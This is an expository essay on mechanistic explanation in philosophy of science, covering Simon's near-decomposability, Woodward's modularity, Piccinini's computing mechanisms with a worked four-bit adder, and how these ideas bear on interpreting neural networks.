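# Mechanistic explanation of computational systems and of neural networks

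## What a mechanistic explanation is

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Cell biologists use such explanations for how proteins are made, engineers for how an engine runs, and neuroscientists for how signals pass between nerve cells. The approach goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Descartes and Boyle hoped to explain all change by bodies moving and pushing on one another. The modern version is not limited to such interactions. The philosophers who developed it are now known as the New Mechanists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), nearly all of them came from programmes that taught the history and philosophy of science together, above all at Chicago and Pittsburgh. They built their account from case studies of scientific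 practice, mostly in biology. More recently, computer scientists have begun to explain trained neural networks in the same way, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

### Parts, activities, organisation

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* (2005) uses the heart as its first example. The phenomenon, meaning the behaviour of the whole system that somebody wants to explain, is that the heart pumps blood. Its main parts are four chambers and four valves. The chambers' activities are contracting and relaxing, and the valves' activity is stopping blood from flowing backwards. The organisation is partly spatial, since a valve sits at the exit of each chamber, and partly temporal, since the two upper chambers contract together and the two lower ones follow. If the valves were reversed, each part would still do what it did before, but no blood would go out into the arteries. Each part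 may itself be a mechanism with its own parts, and the heart is part of the circulatory system, so the same kind of explanation can continue at lower and higher levels.

A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and swapping two grains changes nothing, whereas swapping two wheels of the clock will probably stop it.

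Philosophers have defined "mechanism" in many ways. Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition required parts that interact according to direct causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, objected that biologists rarely have such laws. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They instead defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and a finishing one. Activities are what verbs name, such as binding, unwinding and opening. Bechtel and Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They were wary of describing mechanisms in terms of start and finish because this suggests a linear sequence, whereas a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to its surroundings.

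Glennan and others later settled on a "minimal" definition, which most of the field has adopted. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts, or entities, whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for that phenomenon. The definition omits the word "regular" because some mechanisms work only once or erratically. It also omits "function" because some mechanisms serve no purpose. The parts of the greenhouse effect (sun, earth, gases), for example, radiate and absorb heat, but not for any purpose. The definition also leaves out James Woodward's requirement that one be able to change each component's behaviour independently of the others, so a system whose parts can hardly be changed separately can still be a mechanism.

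Some critics say this minimal notion of mechanism is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by listing things the notion excludes, including correlations, mathematical proofs, fundamental laws and jigsaw puzzles (the pieces of a finished puzzle are arranged, but they don't do anything). This response is fair, but almost every physical system that does something still counts as a mechanism. Calling a system a mechanism therefore tells us very little about whether anyone can explain it part by part.

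### Why a law may leave the question open

The New Mechanists were reacting against an older view, called the covering-law view. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and a statement of the circumstances. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column first drops a little, then rises fast. The circumstances are that a glass tube partly filled with mercury has been put in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The drop and the rise can be deduced from these premises. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the deduction be valid and need at least one law, and that its premises be testable and true. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and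 differ only in whether someone has the premises before the event or finds them afterwards.

The trouble is that many deductions of this form explain nothing. From the length of a flagpole's shadow and the height of the sun one can work out how tall the pole is, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, takes the case of Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off,

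λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4),

where λ is a wavelength in ångströms and n a whole number above 2. For n = 3 it yields about 6562, which is where hydrogen's red line lies. The formula is accurate, and nobody thinks it explains why the lines are where they are. Cummins concludes that laws of this sort only state what happens, and that in the special sciences they are usually the thing in need of explanation. Psychologists even call them "effects".

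He also describes two devices that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught at school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The same law covers both devices, namely that given two numerals, the device returns their product. From that law one can deduce every answer either device will give, but not how the device arrives at it. The difference shows only in a side effect, the time each device takes. The repeated adder takes about twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the school method's time jumps roughly when the multiplier gains a digit.

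Hempel and Oppenheim's own thermometer example supports the same point. When a thermometer is placed in hot water, the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. This explanation is persuasive because it describes the parts and what they do in what order. If it were replaced with the generalisation that mercury columns in hot water drop and then rise, the deduction would still meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but a puzzled observer would still not understand why this happens. Machamer and colleagues make the general claim that explanation lies in "the activities that sustain the regularities".

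Cummins overstates his case, since laws can explain some things. Siegel and Craver's *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* gives the example of a girl whose balloon pops while she is heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p and volume V of a gas to its temperature T, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The law helps explain the pop because it shows how the volume would have differed if she had left the temperature alone. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated; it only states in symbols that they do. The balloon's gas expands because its molecules move faster and strike the rubber harder.

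Anna's question about her balloon is about the event's causal history, and philosophers call the answer an etiological explanation. The question about gases is about inner workings, and its answer is a constitutive explanation. Siegel and Craver use the kidney as an example where both make sense. One can explain how kidneys came to regulate the concentration of the blood by describing their development or evolution, or explain how a kidney does it now by describing its filters and tubules. A neural network also has both a history, its training, and present workings, and someone could know the training procedure in full without knowing how the finished network does anything.

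### The mechanism and the model of it

Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish a mechanism, which is in the world, from an explanation, which people produce. Hearts, for example, pumped blood for hundreds of millions of years before anyone drew a diagram of one. People explain mechanisms with models, such as diagrams, descriptions, equations and simulations. A good model leaves most things out. A model can also seem to make sense of a phenomenon while being wrong in every important respect.

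Machamer and colleagues retell a famous case from biology in which a proposed mechanism would have produced the phenomenon but was false. In 1954 James Watson proposed that a strand of RNA has a row of holes, each with a shape that depends on the chemical bases around it. Different amino acids would fit into different holes and bond with their neighbours, forming a protein with its amino acids in the right order. The proposal had parts, activities and organisation, but biochemists found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs a great deal, so the holes could not explain why their proteins differ so much. The order comes from another molecule, messenger RNA, which pairs with the small transfer RNAs that deliver the amino acids.

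Philosophers distinguish a how-possibly model, which describes one way a phenomenon might come about, from a how-actually model, which describes the way it does. Both give the same feeling of understanding, and only evidence about the parts can distinguish them. David Kaplan and Craver require that at least some elements of an explanatory model correspond to elements of the mechanism.

A model must also describe the mechanism for a particular phenomenon. The heart, for example, pumps blood, makes two audible thuds, and produces the electrical trace on a hospital monitor. To explain the pumping, we divide the heart into four chambers. To explain the thuds, we focus chiefly on the valves, whose closing sets off the vibrations. The parts relevant to the electrical trace include a patch of pacemaker tissue and the conducting fibres that run from it through the heart's walls, and the division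 into four chambers matters much less. All three ways of dividing the heart are correct. The New Mechanists sometimes call the underlying principle Glennan's Law: every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism.

A mechanistic explanation must divide a system into working parts, or components, which are pieces that contribute to the phenomenon being explained. Not every division does this. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow Craver's example of dicing a system into little cubes, none of which would perform an operation that helps to explain anything. Two researchers who divide the same system differently may be explaining different phenomena. If they are explaining the same phenomenon and still disagree, they need experiments to find out which pieces contribute to it.

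### Neural networks and mechanistic interpretability

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the results and a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

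The result a is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the units but not the weights, which start out random. They define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A computer then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. This procedure, called gradient descent, sets the weights without anyone deciding what a particular unit is for.

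Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of ordinary units processes each token separately. Both heads and blocks take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. Because all the components share the stream, a head in the second layer can affect a unit in the thirtieth without a direct connection between them. The model uses the stream at the last token to compute a probability for each possible next token.

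*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), which adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The researcher Chris Olah has compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program from its machine code, without the source. More familiar tools for explaining AI systems, such as LIME and SHAP, attribute a particular output to parts of the input without examining the network's internal steps. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look instead for properties that a network represents internally, called features, and for connected components that together carry out a task, called circuits. In one image-recognition network, they found units that respond to curves and feed into later units that respond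 to more complicated shapes.

The approach assumes that a network's components take on specific roles during training, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka state explicitly. This kind of assumption holds for a pump or a computer chip because an engineer gave each part its job. Gradient descent does not guarantee it, because the usual loss measures only the output. A network in which every unit has one clear task and a network that spreads each task over thousands of units get the same score if their outputs agree. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the assumption. They also acknowledge that most research so far has recovered only fragments of networks.

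A trained network is a mechanism under the minimal definition, since its parts act on one another and together produce the output. That doesn't guarantee that people can explain it by its parts. Herbert Simon, writing in the 1960s, thought such explanations depend on near-decomposability, meaning that a system's parts interact much more strongly within subsystems than between them. Two questions are whether this is the property a system needs, and whether networks that nobody designed part by part have the property they need.

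## Near-decomposability: why some systems can be explained part by part

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962), an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, looked for properties that complex systems as different as firms, molecules and organisms share. He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple, so that even someone who knows the parts and their laws can't easily work out what the whole will do. He noticed that most such systems consist of subsystems, which in turn consist of smaller subsystems, and that many are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a subsystem are stronger than interactions between subsystems. For example, employees usually interact more with people in their own department than with people in others, and the forces within a molecule are stronger than the forces between molecules.

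### A building with rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick inner walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature has evened out across the whole building.

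Simon records the rate of heat flow between each pair of cubicles, per degree of temperature difference, in a square table, or matrix. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon calls such a matrix nearly decomposable. If the entries outside the blocks were all zero, the rooms would be separate systems.

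In a system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each depends only on aggregate properties of the others, here the average temperature of each room rather than the temperatures of particular cubicles. Ando and Simon had worked out the mathematics the year before in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), and Hartfiel later gave a proof for matrices of probabilities in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996).

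The smallest case has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Let heat flow at rate 1 between cubicles in the same room and at rate 0.01 between cubicles that face each other through the wall:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

If A1 also stands for that cubicle's temperature, and so on, then

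dA1/dt = (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1),

and the other three equations have the same form. Adding and subtracting them shows how fast each kind of difference dies away. The sum of the differences within the two rooms, (A1 − A2) + (B1 − B2), decays at rate 2, meaning that it shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t). The quantity (A1 − A2) − (B1 − B2) decays at rate 2.02. The difference between the two rooms' averages decays at rate 0.02. The rooms therefore even out about 100 times faster than the building does.

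Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 10, 14 and 6 degrees. By time 3, both cubicles in room A are at about 19.7 degrees and both in room B are at about 10.3. The two rooms take until about time 300 to come as close to each other in temperature as the cubicles within each room are at time 3. For nearly all of that period, one thermometer per room is enough, because the average of room A changes at a rate of 0.01 times the difference between the two averages, however much the temperatures vary within each room.

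If the rate through the wall rises from 0.01 to 1, the three differences decay at rates 2, 4 and 2, so the rooms equalize as fast as the cubicles inside them do. The building is now a ring of four cubicles, and pairing A1 with B1 makes as much sense as pairing it with A2. Describing the building by its rooms is not useful at any stage.

Whether a system counts as nearly decomposable depends partly on the threshold, ε. The covalent bonds that hold molecules together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 for hydrogen bonds, so setting ε just below the covalent figure divides a substance into molecules. It also depends on the time-scale. In Weinberger's example from *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, rain affects the wheat harvest over a few years and the harvest doesn't affect the rain, but over a century farming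 changes the climate. The modules that Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015) find by tracking how far a disturbance spreads also vary with the time-scale and with the system's state.

Simon admitted that very few of the systems one can imagine have a nearly decomposable matrix. He nevertheless thought such systems were common in nature, and suggested an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. The price of a commodity, for example, depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others. He allowed for exceptions such as consumption, which has strong links to most parts of the economy.

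### From weak links to explanation

Near-decomposability would account for why a system can be explained by its parts. Someone studying temperatures in a building can study one room for a few hours and ignore the rest, because the other rooms barely affect it in that time. The room's average temperature is enough to describe its effect on the others. To describe the whole building, one combines the models of the rooms with a small model of how their average temperatures affect one another. Ando and Simon found that, in general, a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem.

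Analysing a system part by part can greatly reduce the number of interactions to consider. A building with ten rooms of ten cubicles has 4,950 pairs of cubicles. Taken room by room, it has 45 pairs within each room and 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 in total, which can be analysed in eleven separate batches, one for each room and one for the pairs of rooms. Simon thought we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack this kind of structure, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people are capable of. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, agree that reverse engineering assumes near-decomposability.

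The links between parts may not have to be weak. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that a car's engine is clearly a module, yet the car depends on it completely. The engine is a module because the rest of the car doesn't interact with every piston and valve. It has a narrow interface, meaning that only a few quantities pass between it and the other components. Similarly, one bit passed from one digital circuit to another can completely change what the second one does. People can study a part with a narrow interface separately, even if its effects are strong, provided they know what comes in through the interface.

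Weak or sparse links can still have large effects. Suppose room B has a sprinkler that goes off at 60 degrees and the room is at 59.9. A little heat leaking through the wall will set off the sprinkler and flood the room. Watson and Pollack describe a network of genes with strong links inside each group and weak ones between groups, in which the most stable state of a group still depends heavily on the state of the rest of the network.

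Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complex systems, raised this problem in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He agreed that complex systems have a hierarchical structure, but added that they also have connections that cut across it. These connections are nonlinear, so their effects are not proportional to their causes and are hard to predict. He therefore found Simon's hope that they don't matter much "a little optimistic", and suggested that complex systems may be both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

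Nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out results like Simon's. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, proved similar ones for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear economic system. But Cilliers is right that we can't assume they hold for other kinds. To show that the parts of a nonlinear system are nearly independent, somebody has to disturb one part and measure what happens to the others. A diagram with few lines between its boxes, or a matrix with small numbers outside its blocks, is not enough.

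### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

Even if the parts of a system are nearly independent, one can work out the behaviour of the whole from them only if each part follows the same rules in the whole as it did when studied separately. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, requires a version of this of any acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe each component's behaviour using a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions. It must also be possible, at least in principle, to change the generalisation for one component without changing those for the others. Woodward calls a system that meets this last condition modular.

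His simplest example is a block sliding down a ramp. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of mg sin θ, where m is the block's mass, g the strength of gravity and θ the angle of the ramp. Friction holds it back with a force of μN, where N is the force pressing the block against the ramp and μ depends on the two surfaces. Greasing the ramp lowers μ but does nothing to the formula for gravity. Taking the ramp to the moon lowers g, and with it N, so there is less friction, but the friction is still μN. Since the two formulas change separately, anyone can work out how the block will move under new conditions from

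acceleration = g sin θ − μg cos θ.

Biologists rely on the same condition. The bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. According to François Jacob and Jacques Monod, a regulatory gene produces a protein that blocks the genes for these enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the protein. If so, bacteria with a broken regulatory gene should make the enzymes even without lactose, and they do. If lactose switched the enzyme genes on directly, breaking the regulatory gene would not have this effect. The test works only if breaking that gene leaves the rules for the enzyme genes unchanged. Woodward doubts that the box-and-arrow diagrams in psychology meet the condition, because psychologists rarely show that they can change what one box does independently of the others.

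Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, clarifies modularity in this sense with a contraption in which opening a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book, by way of golf balls, a toy bus and a mousetrap. If someone cuts the string that releases the bus, the page won't turn. The contraption is still modular, because rolling the bus down its ramp by hand still makes everything after it work as before. A modular system can also be nonlinear. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so the effect of one cause depends on the other, but soaking the match in water doesn't change what a lit match does to firewood.

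Woodward's example of a failure is an imaginary network of genes, devised by Greenspan, in which knocking out one gene makes links appear and disappear among the others. Someone who knocked out genes one at a time would learn about a series of different networks and not much about the original. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls modular systems "epistemically convenient" because they make controlled experiments so easy to use, but she disputes the view that all causal systems are modular.

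Woodward's condition and near-decomposability can each hold without the other. In the ring of four cubicles, heat flows equally well through every wall, so no grouping into rooms is useful. Woodward's condition still holds, because one wall could be insulated without altering the others. Conversely, a network of genes might consist of tight clusters with few links between them, yet violate Woodward's condition by rearranging itself whenever one gene is missing.

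### Whether explanation requires it

The minimal definition of a mechanism requires neither property, which leaves open whether people can explain a mechanism that lacks them. The ring of four cubicles isn't nearly decomposable, but we can still explain it well by its parts, by describing how heat crosses each wall and solving four equations. Povich and Craver point out that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no level of organisation between the whole and the individual nodes. The explanation then has to go straight from one to the other. This works for four cubicles, and it may work for a great many parts if they are all alike. For a million parts that all behave differently, it amounts to a simulation, which may let someone predict everything the system does without being able to say what any group of parts contributes.

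Weinberger argues that some causal explanations do depend on decomposition, using the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Extra water from the tap makes the bath deeper, which raises the pressure at the bottom and pushes water out faster. Eventually water leaves as fast as it enters, so the final outflow depends on the tap alone. A model of the final values has an arrow straight from inflow to outflow and leaves out the steps in between. Recovering them requires treating the depth as changing slowly while pressure and outflow adjust to it immediately. This amounts to dividing the variables into nearly independent subsystems. The argument is convincing for the bathtub, but one example can't show that every mechanism needs such a division.

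Biochemical pathways, which are chains of reactions in cells, are a harder test. Biochemists often isolate the parts of a pathway, study them separately and use the results to explain the whole. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) regard this kind of decomposition as a useful strategy that can fail, because nature doesn't always divide into parts in the way it requires. They took biochemists to be assuming that pathways are nearly decomposable, and doubted that this was true. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, replies that near-decomposability is the wrong property to look for, and that Bechtel and Richardson exaggerate the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause. White argues that the strategy instead requires the causal laws governing each part to stay the same when the part is back in the pathway,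 which is possible even with strong feedback. But these laws are very sensitive to context, so White concludes that biochemists may often not be justified in relying on the strategy.

White's condition is close to Woodward's, and explanation by parts requires it. If a part follows different rules once it is back among the others, we learn little about the whole by studying it separately. Near-decomposability is not essential in the same way, but a large system with neither weak links nor narrow interfaces has too much for people to keep track of, even if every part obeys the same laws everywhere.

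### Watchmakers, safes and the systems we notice

Simon also had a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems to be common. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and if the phone rings before he has finished, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption costs him only the subassembly he is working on. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy swaps the two names.)

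Simon calculated that if each watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption whenever he adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This is wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer systems course at MIT, gives the correct calculation. With a chance p of interruption, adding a part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try all the earlier parts must be in place. If S_k is the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts, then S_0 = 0 and

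S_k = T + T × S_(k−1),

which works out as

S_k = T × (T^k − 1) / (T − 1).

For p = 0.01 and k = 1,000, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps on average. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten pieces (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself) at between 10 and 11 steps each, for a total of 1,174. Hora is therefore 1,973 times as fast. Simon mistakenly compared the work each man loses per interruption. He should have compared the work lost per attempt, because interruptions ruin almost all of Tempus's attempts but only about one in ten of Hora's.

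The result also depends heavily on p. With one interruption per thousand parts, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. Simon said that nobody should take his number seriously as an estimate for biology. His point was that complex things arise much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

Critics have questioned whether the watchmaker story applies to evolution. Bechtel and Stufflebeam objected that watches don't reproduce and that evolution doesn't add components one after another. Povich and Craver reply that this misses the point, which is that nearly decomposable systems survive random disturbances better, and they cite studies in which modular networks held up better under random attack. Watson and Pollack object more specifically that both watchmakers already know how to put a watch together,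 whereas evolution has to search for designs that work.

Another of Simon's examples does involve a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries the 100^10 combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. A researcher trying to work out a mechanism is in a similar position. If the parts are nearly independent, a correct guess about one of them will show up in experiments on that part. If they aren't, the guess may look wrong until all the other guesses are right too. Watson and Pollack observe that the clicking dials are completely independent, so the example doesn't show what happens when the parts still affect one another somewhat. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*,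 Simon (2002) claimed directly that under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others.

Simon also gave an explanation that doesn't involve selection. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds. Once these are used up within a molecule, only weaker forces are left to link it to others. People are similarly limited, since they can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be close friends with everybody.

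These reasons apply to systems that grew out of stable pieces, went through selection or have parts with a limited capacity to interact. Saltzer notes that some human inventions went through no such process. The World Wide Web and the operating system MS-DOS had almost no hierarchy at first, and people added some later. The watchmaker parable doesn't show whether gradient descent favours decomposable structure.

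The evidence that nearly decomposable systems are common may also be misleading. Simon asked whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it only looks hierarchical because we miss the aspects of it that are not. He thought his argument about evolution made the first explanation "at least half the truth", but he left the question open. Saltzer gives the example of the weather, which he says meteorologists model as a hierarchy because this makes the calculations manageable, not because it is a good model. A long list of successful mechanistic explanations is therefore weak evidence that the next system can also be explained part by part, since scientists tend to drop the systems that can't be, or to describe them as if they could.

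## How a computing system is explained by its mechanism

Computers are easy to explain by their parts because engineers give every part a job and document it. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computing Mechanisms* that a computer is a mechanism in the same sense as a heart or an engine, but one whose function is to compute. Engineers explain a computer by its processor, memory, and input and output devices. They explain the processor by its registers and circuits, and the circuits by logic gates, which turn one or two digits into one or two others. The computational explanation stops at the gates because, although a gate can be explained by its transistors, that explanation does not divide the gate's computation into simpler ones.

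On this account, to compute is to manipulate vehicles by a rule sensitive only to certain differences among them. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini describes a vehicle as a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it and leave it, such as the voltage on a wire. In a digital computer, the vehicles are strings of digits. Voltages close to one value count as a 0, voltages close to another count as a 1, and the rest aren't digits. If the two values are 0 and 5 volts, a gate must respond to 0.1 and 0.2 volts similarly enough that no later gate outputs a different digit. The rule covers every string the device can take in, and its result depends on the string's digits and their order. The fan and the battery keep the computer running, but they don't manipulate digits, so they aren't part of the explanation of what it computes.

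Because computing is the mechanism's function, the mechanism can compute incorrectly. Suppose a calculator with a broken part gives 5 for 6 + 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that if computing only required causes and effects that match some mathematical function, this calculator would be computing a different function correctly. On the mechanistic account, it made a mistake.

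The account also implies that rocks don't compute, which is harder to establish than it sounds. In the encyclopedia's example, a rock in the morning sun warms through four temperatures. If someone labels the first and third 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock's history matches that of a device that flips its output at every step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used mappings of this kind to argue that almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation. But on Piccinini's account, the rock doesn't compute because it has no parts whose function is to handle 0s and 1s.

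### The same computation in different materials

The rule for a computation refers to digits but not to what they are made of. Piccinini calls this medium independence. Fuentes explains it in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* using Piccinini's comparison of a mousetrap with a device that takes two values, X and Y, and returns X^Y. People can build a mousetrap from springs, from a laser detector that drops a cage, or from a hole with a piece of cloth over it, but every version has to work on a mouse. The second device doesn't need any particular machinery or any particular material to work on.

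Engineers can build a half-adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits, from transistors or from vacuum tubes. The two circuits have different parts and wiring, but the same diagram of logic gates describes both. They compute the same thing because each gate's response depends only on the types of digit it receives. An engineer could replace every gate with one of another make, and the answers would stay the same as long as each new gate followed the same input-output table as the gate it replaced and the next gate could read its output. The material must still have enough distinguishable states, and the parts must act on one another in the right order and in time.

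### Analysing the task and analysing the device

Robert Cummins, who used two multiplying devices to show why a law can leave the inner workings unexplained, proposed functional analysis. It explains a capacity by dividing it into simpler capacities and showing that exercising these in the right order amounts to exercising the whole capacity. For example, the school method divides multiplication into multiplying by each digit in turn, shifting the results and adding them. Such an analysis need not assign the steps to different parts. In Fuentes's example, a recipe divides cooking into steps, but the whole cook carries out each of them. A mechanistic explanation must also identify which part does what, so some mechanists regard functional analyses as only sketches of mechanisms. Piccinini also objects to Cummins's claim that everything that computes executes a program, in the sense of following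 the steps the program describes. If he were right, simple machines that store no program would execute programs too, and we could no longer say that programmable computers are more powerful because they can execute programs.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Rusanen and Lappi, in *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, give the example of human vision, whose task might be to construct a three-dimensional description of the surroundings from two flat images. This describes the task without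 specifying a mechanism. For a pocket calculator, the three levels might be addition, a procedure that works through binary numerals column by column, and transistors. All three of Marr's levels describe the same device, so they differ from levels of parts and wholes, such as a logic gate and the calculator that contains it.

### A four-bit adder

Piccinini illustrates how gates combine with a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. The places in such a number are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0110 is 6 and 0011 is 3. The circuit, a ripple-carry adder, has one stage for each place, starting with the ones. Each stage receives a digit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the stage before. It produces a sum digit s and a carry c′ for the next stage, such that

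a + b + c = s + 2c′.

In other words, s is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and c′ is 1 if at least two of them are. Five gates are enough for a stage. For 0110 + 0011, the stages do the following:

| Stage | Place value | a | b | Carry in | Sum digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

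The sum digits, read from stage 4 to stage 1, are 1001, which is 9.

If a fault holds the carry out of stage 2 at 0, stages 1 and 2 still produce the same sum digits as before. Stage 3 receives 1, 0 and 0, so its sum digit is 1 and its carry is 0. Stage 4 receives only zeros. The result is 0101, or 5, which is 4 too low. Stage 2 adds twos, so the missing carry was worth two twos, or 4.

Anyone who knows the parts and how they are connected can predict this without trying it, and can predict which other sums will go wrong. The fault makes no difference when stage 2 would have sent a 0 anyway, which happens when the values formed by the last two digits of each number add up to less than 4. This is true of 160 of the 256 possible pairs. For the other 96, the answer is 4 too low, counting the carry out of stage 4 as a fifth digit.

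The law that the device returns the sum of its inputs predicts none of these errors. A device that stored all 256 sums in a table would obey the same law, but damage to one entry would make only that sum wrong. The pattern of errors is therefore evidence about which mechanism is inside. Timing also matters. Piccinini points out that a carry that arrives too late has no effect on the result. If the carry wires start at 0 and the rest of the computer takes the answer before stage 2's carry reaches stage 3, it gets 5 again, even though no part is broken.

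### Narrow interfaces and weak influences

The lower half of the adder, stages 1 and 2, sends a single bit, the carry, to the upper half along one wire. This bit has a strong influence because the upper half adds it to its own digits, so changing the carry always changes the upper half's result. Ignoring the carry makes 96 of the 256 sums wrong, whereas in Simon's nearly decomposable building one can ignore the other rooms for a while.

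The adder is easy to analyse because its interface is narrow. The lower half has four input digits, so there are 16 cases to check. The upper half has four digits and the carry, which makes 32. The total is 48 cases instead of 256, and the reduction grows quickly with size. An adder for 32-digit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, but each of its 32 stages has only eight possible inputs, so there are 256 cases to check. This shortcut depends on Woodward's condition that each stage follows the same rule inside the circuit as it does alone. It also depends on the carry containing little information about the lower digits. Six combinations of final digits produce a carry, from 1 + 3 to 3 + 3, and the upper half responds to all six in the same way.

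The philosopher John Haugeland defined components by their interfaces, which are points of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple" (quoted in Aizawa's *Haugeland on Systems*). Adams and Maher describe the idea in terms of bandwidth in *Cognitive Spread*. For example, a university department discusses at length whom to hire, then sends the dean a short report. The report may contain little more than a name and still commit the university to decades of salary. Bandwidth has to include time, because a single wire that carries a million digits one after another is not a narrow interface.

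Aizawa objects that the muscles of the eye and the calf have no interface with each other, yet anatomists count them as parts of one muscular system. This is a problem for Haugeland's definition of a system, but it matters less for explaining how a system does something, since anatomists group these muscles by what they have in common and not because they produce an effect together.

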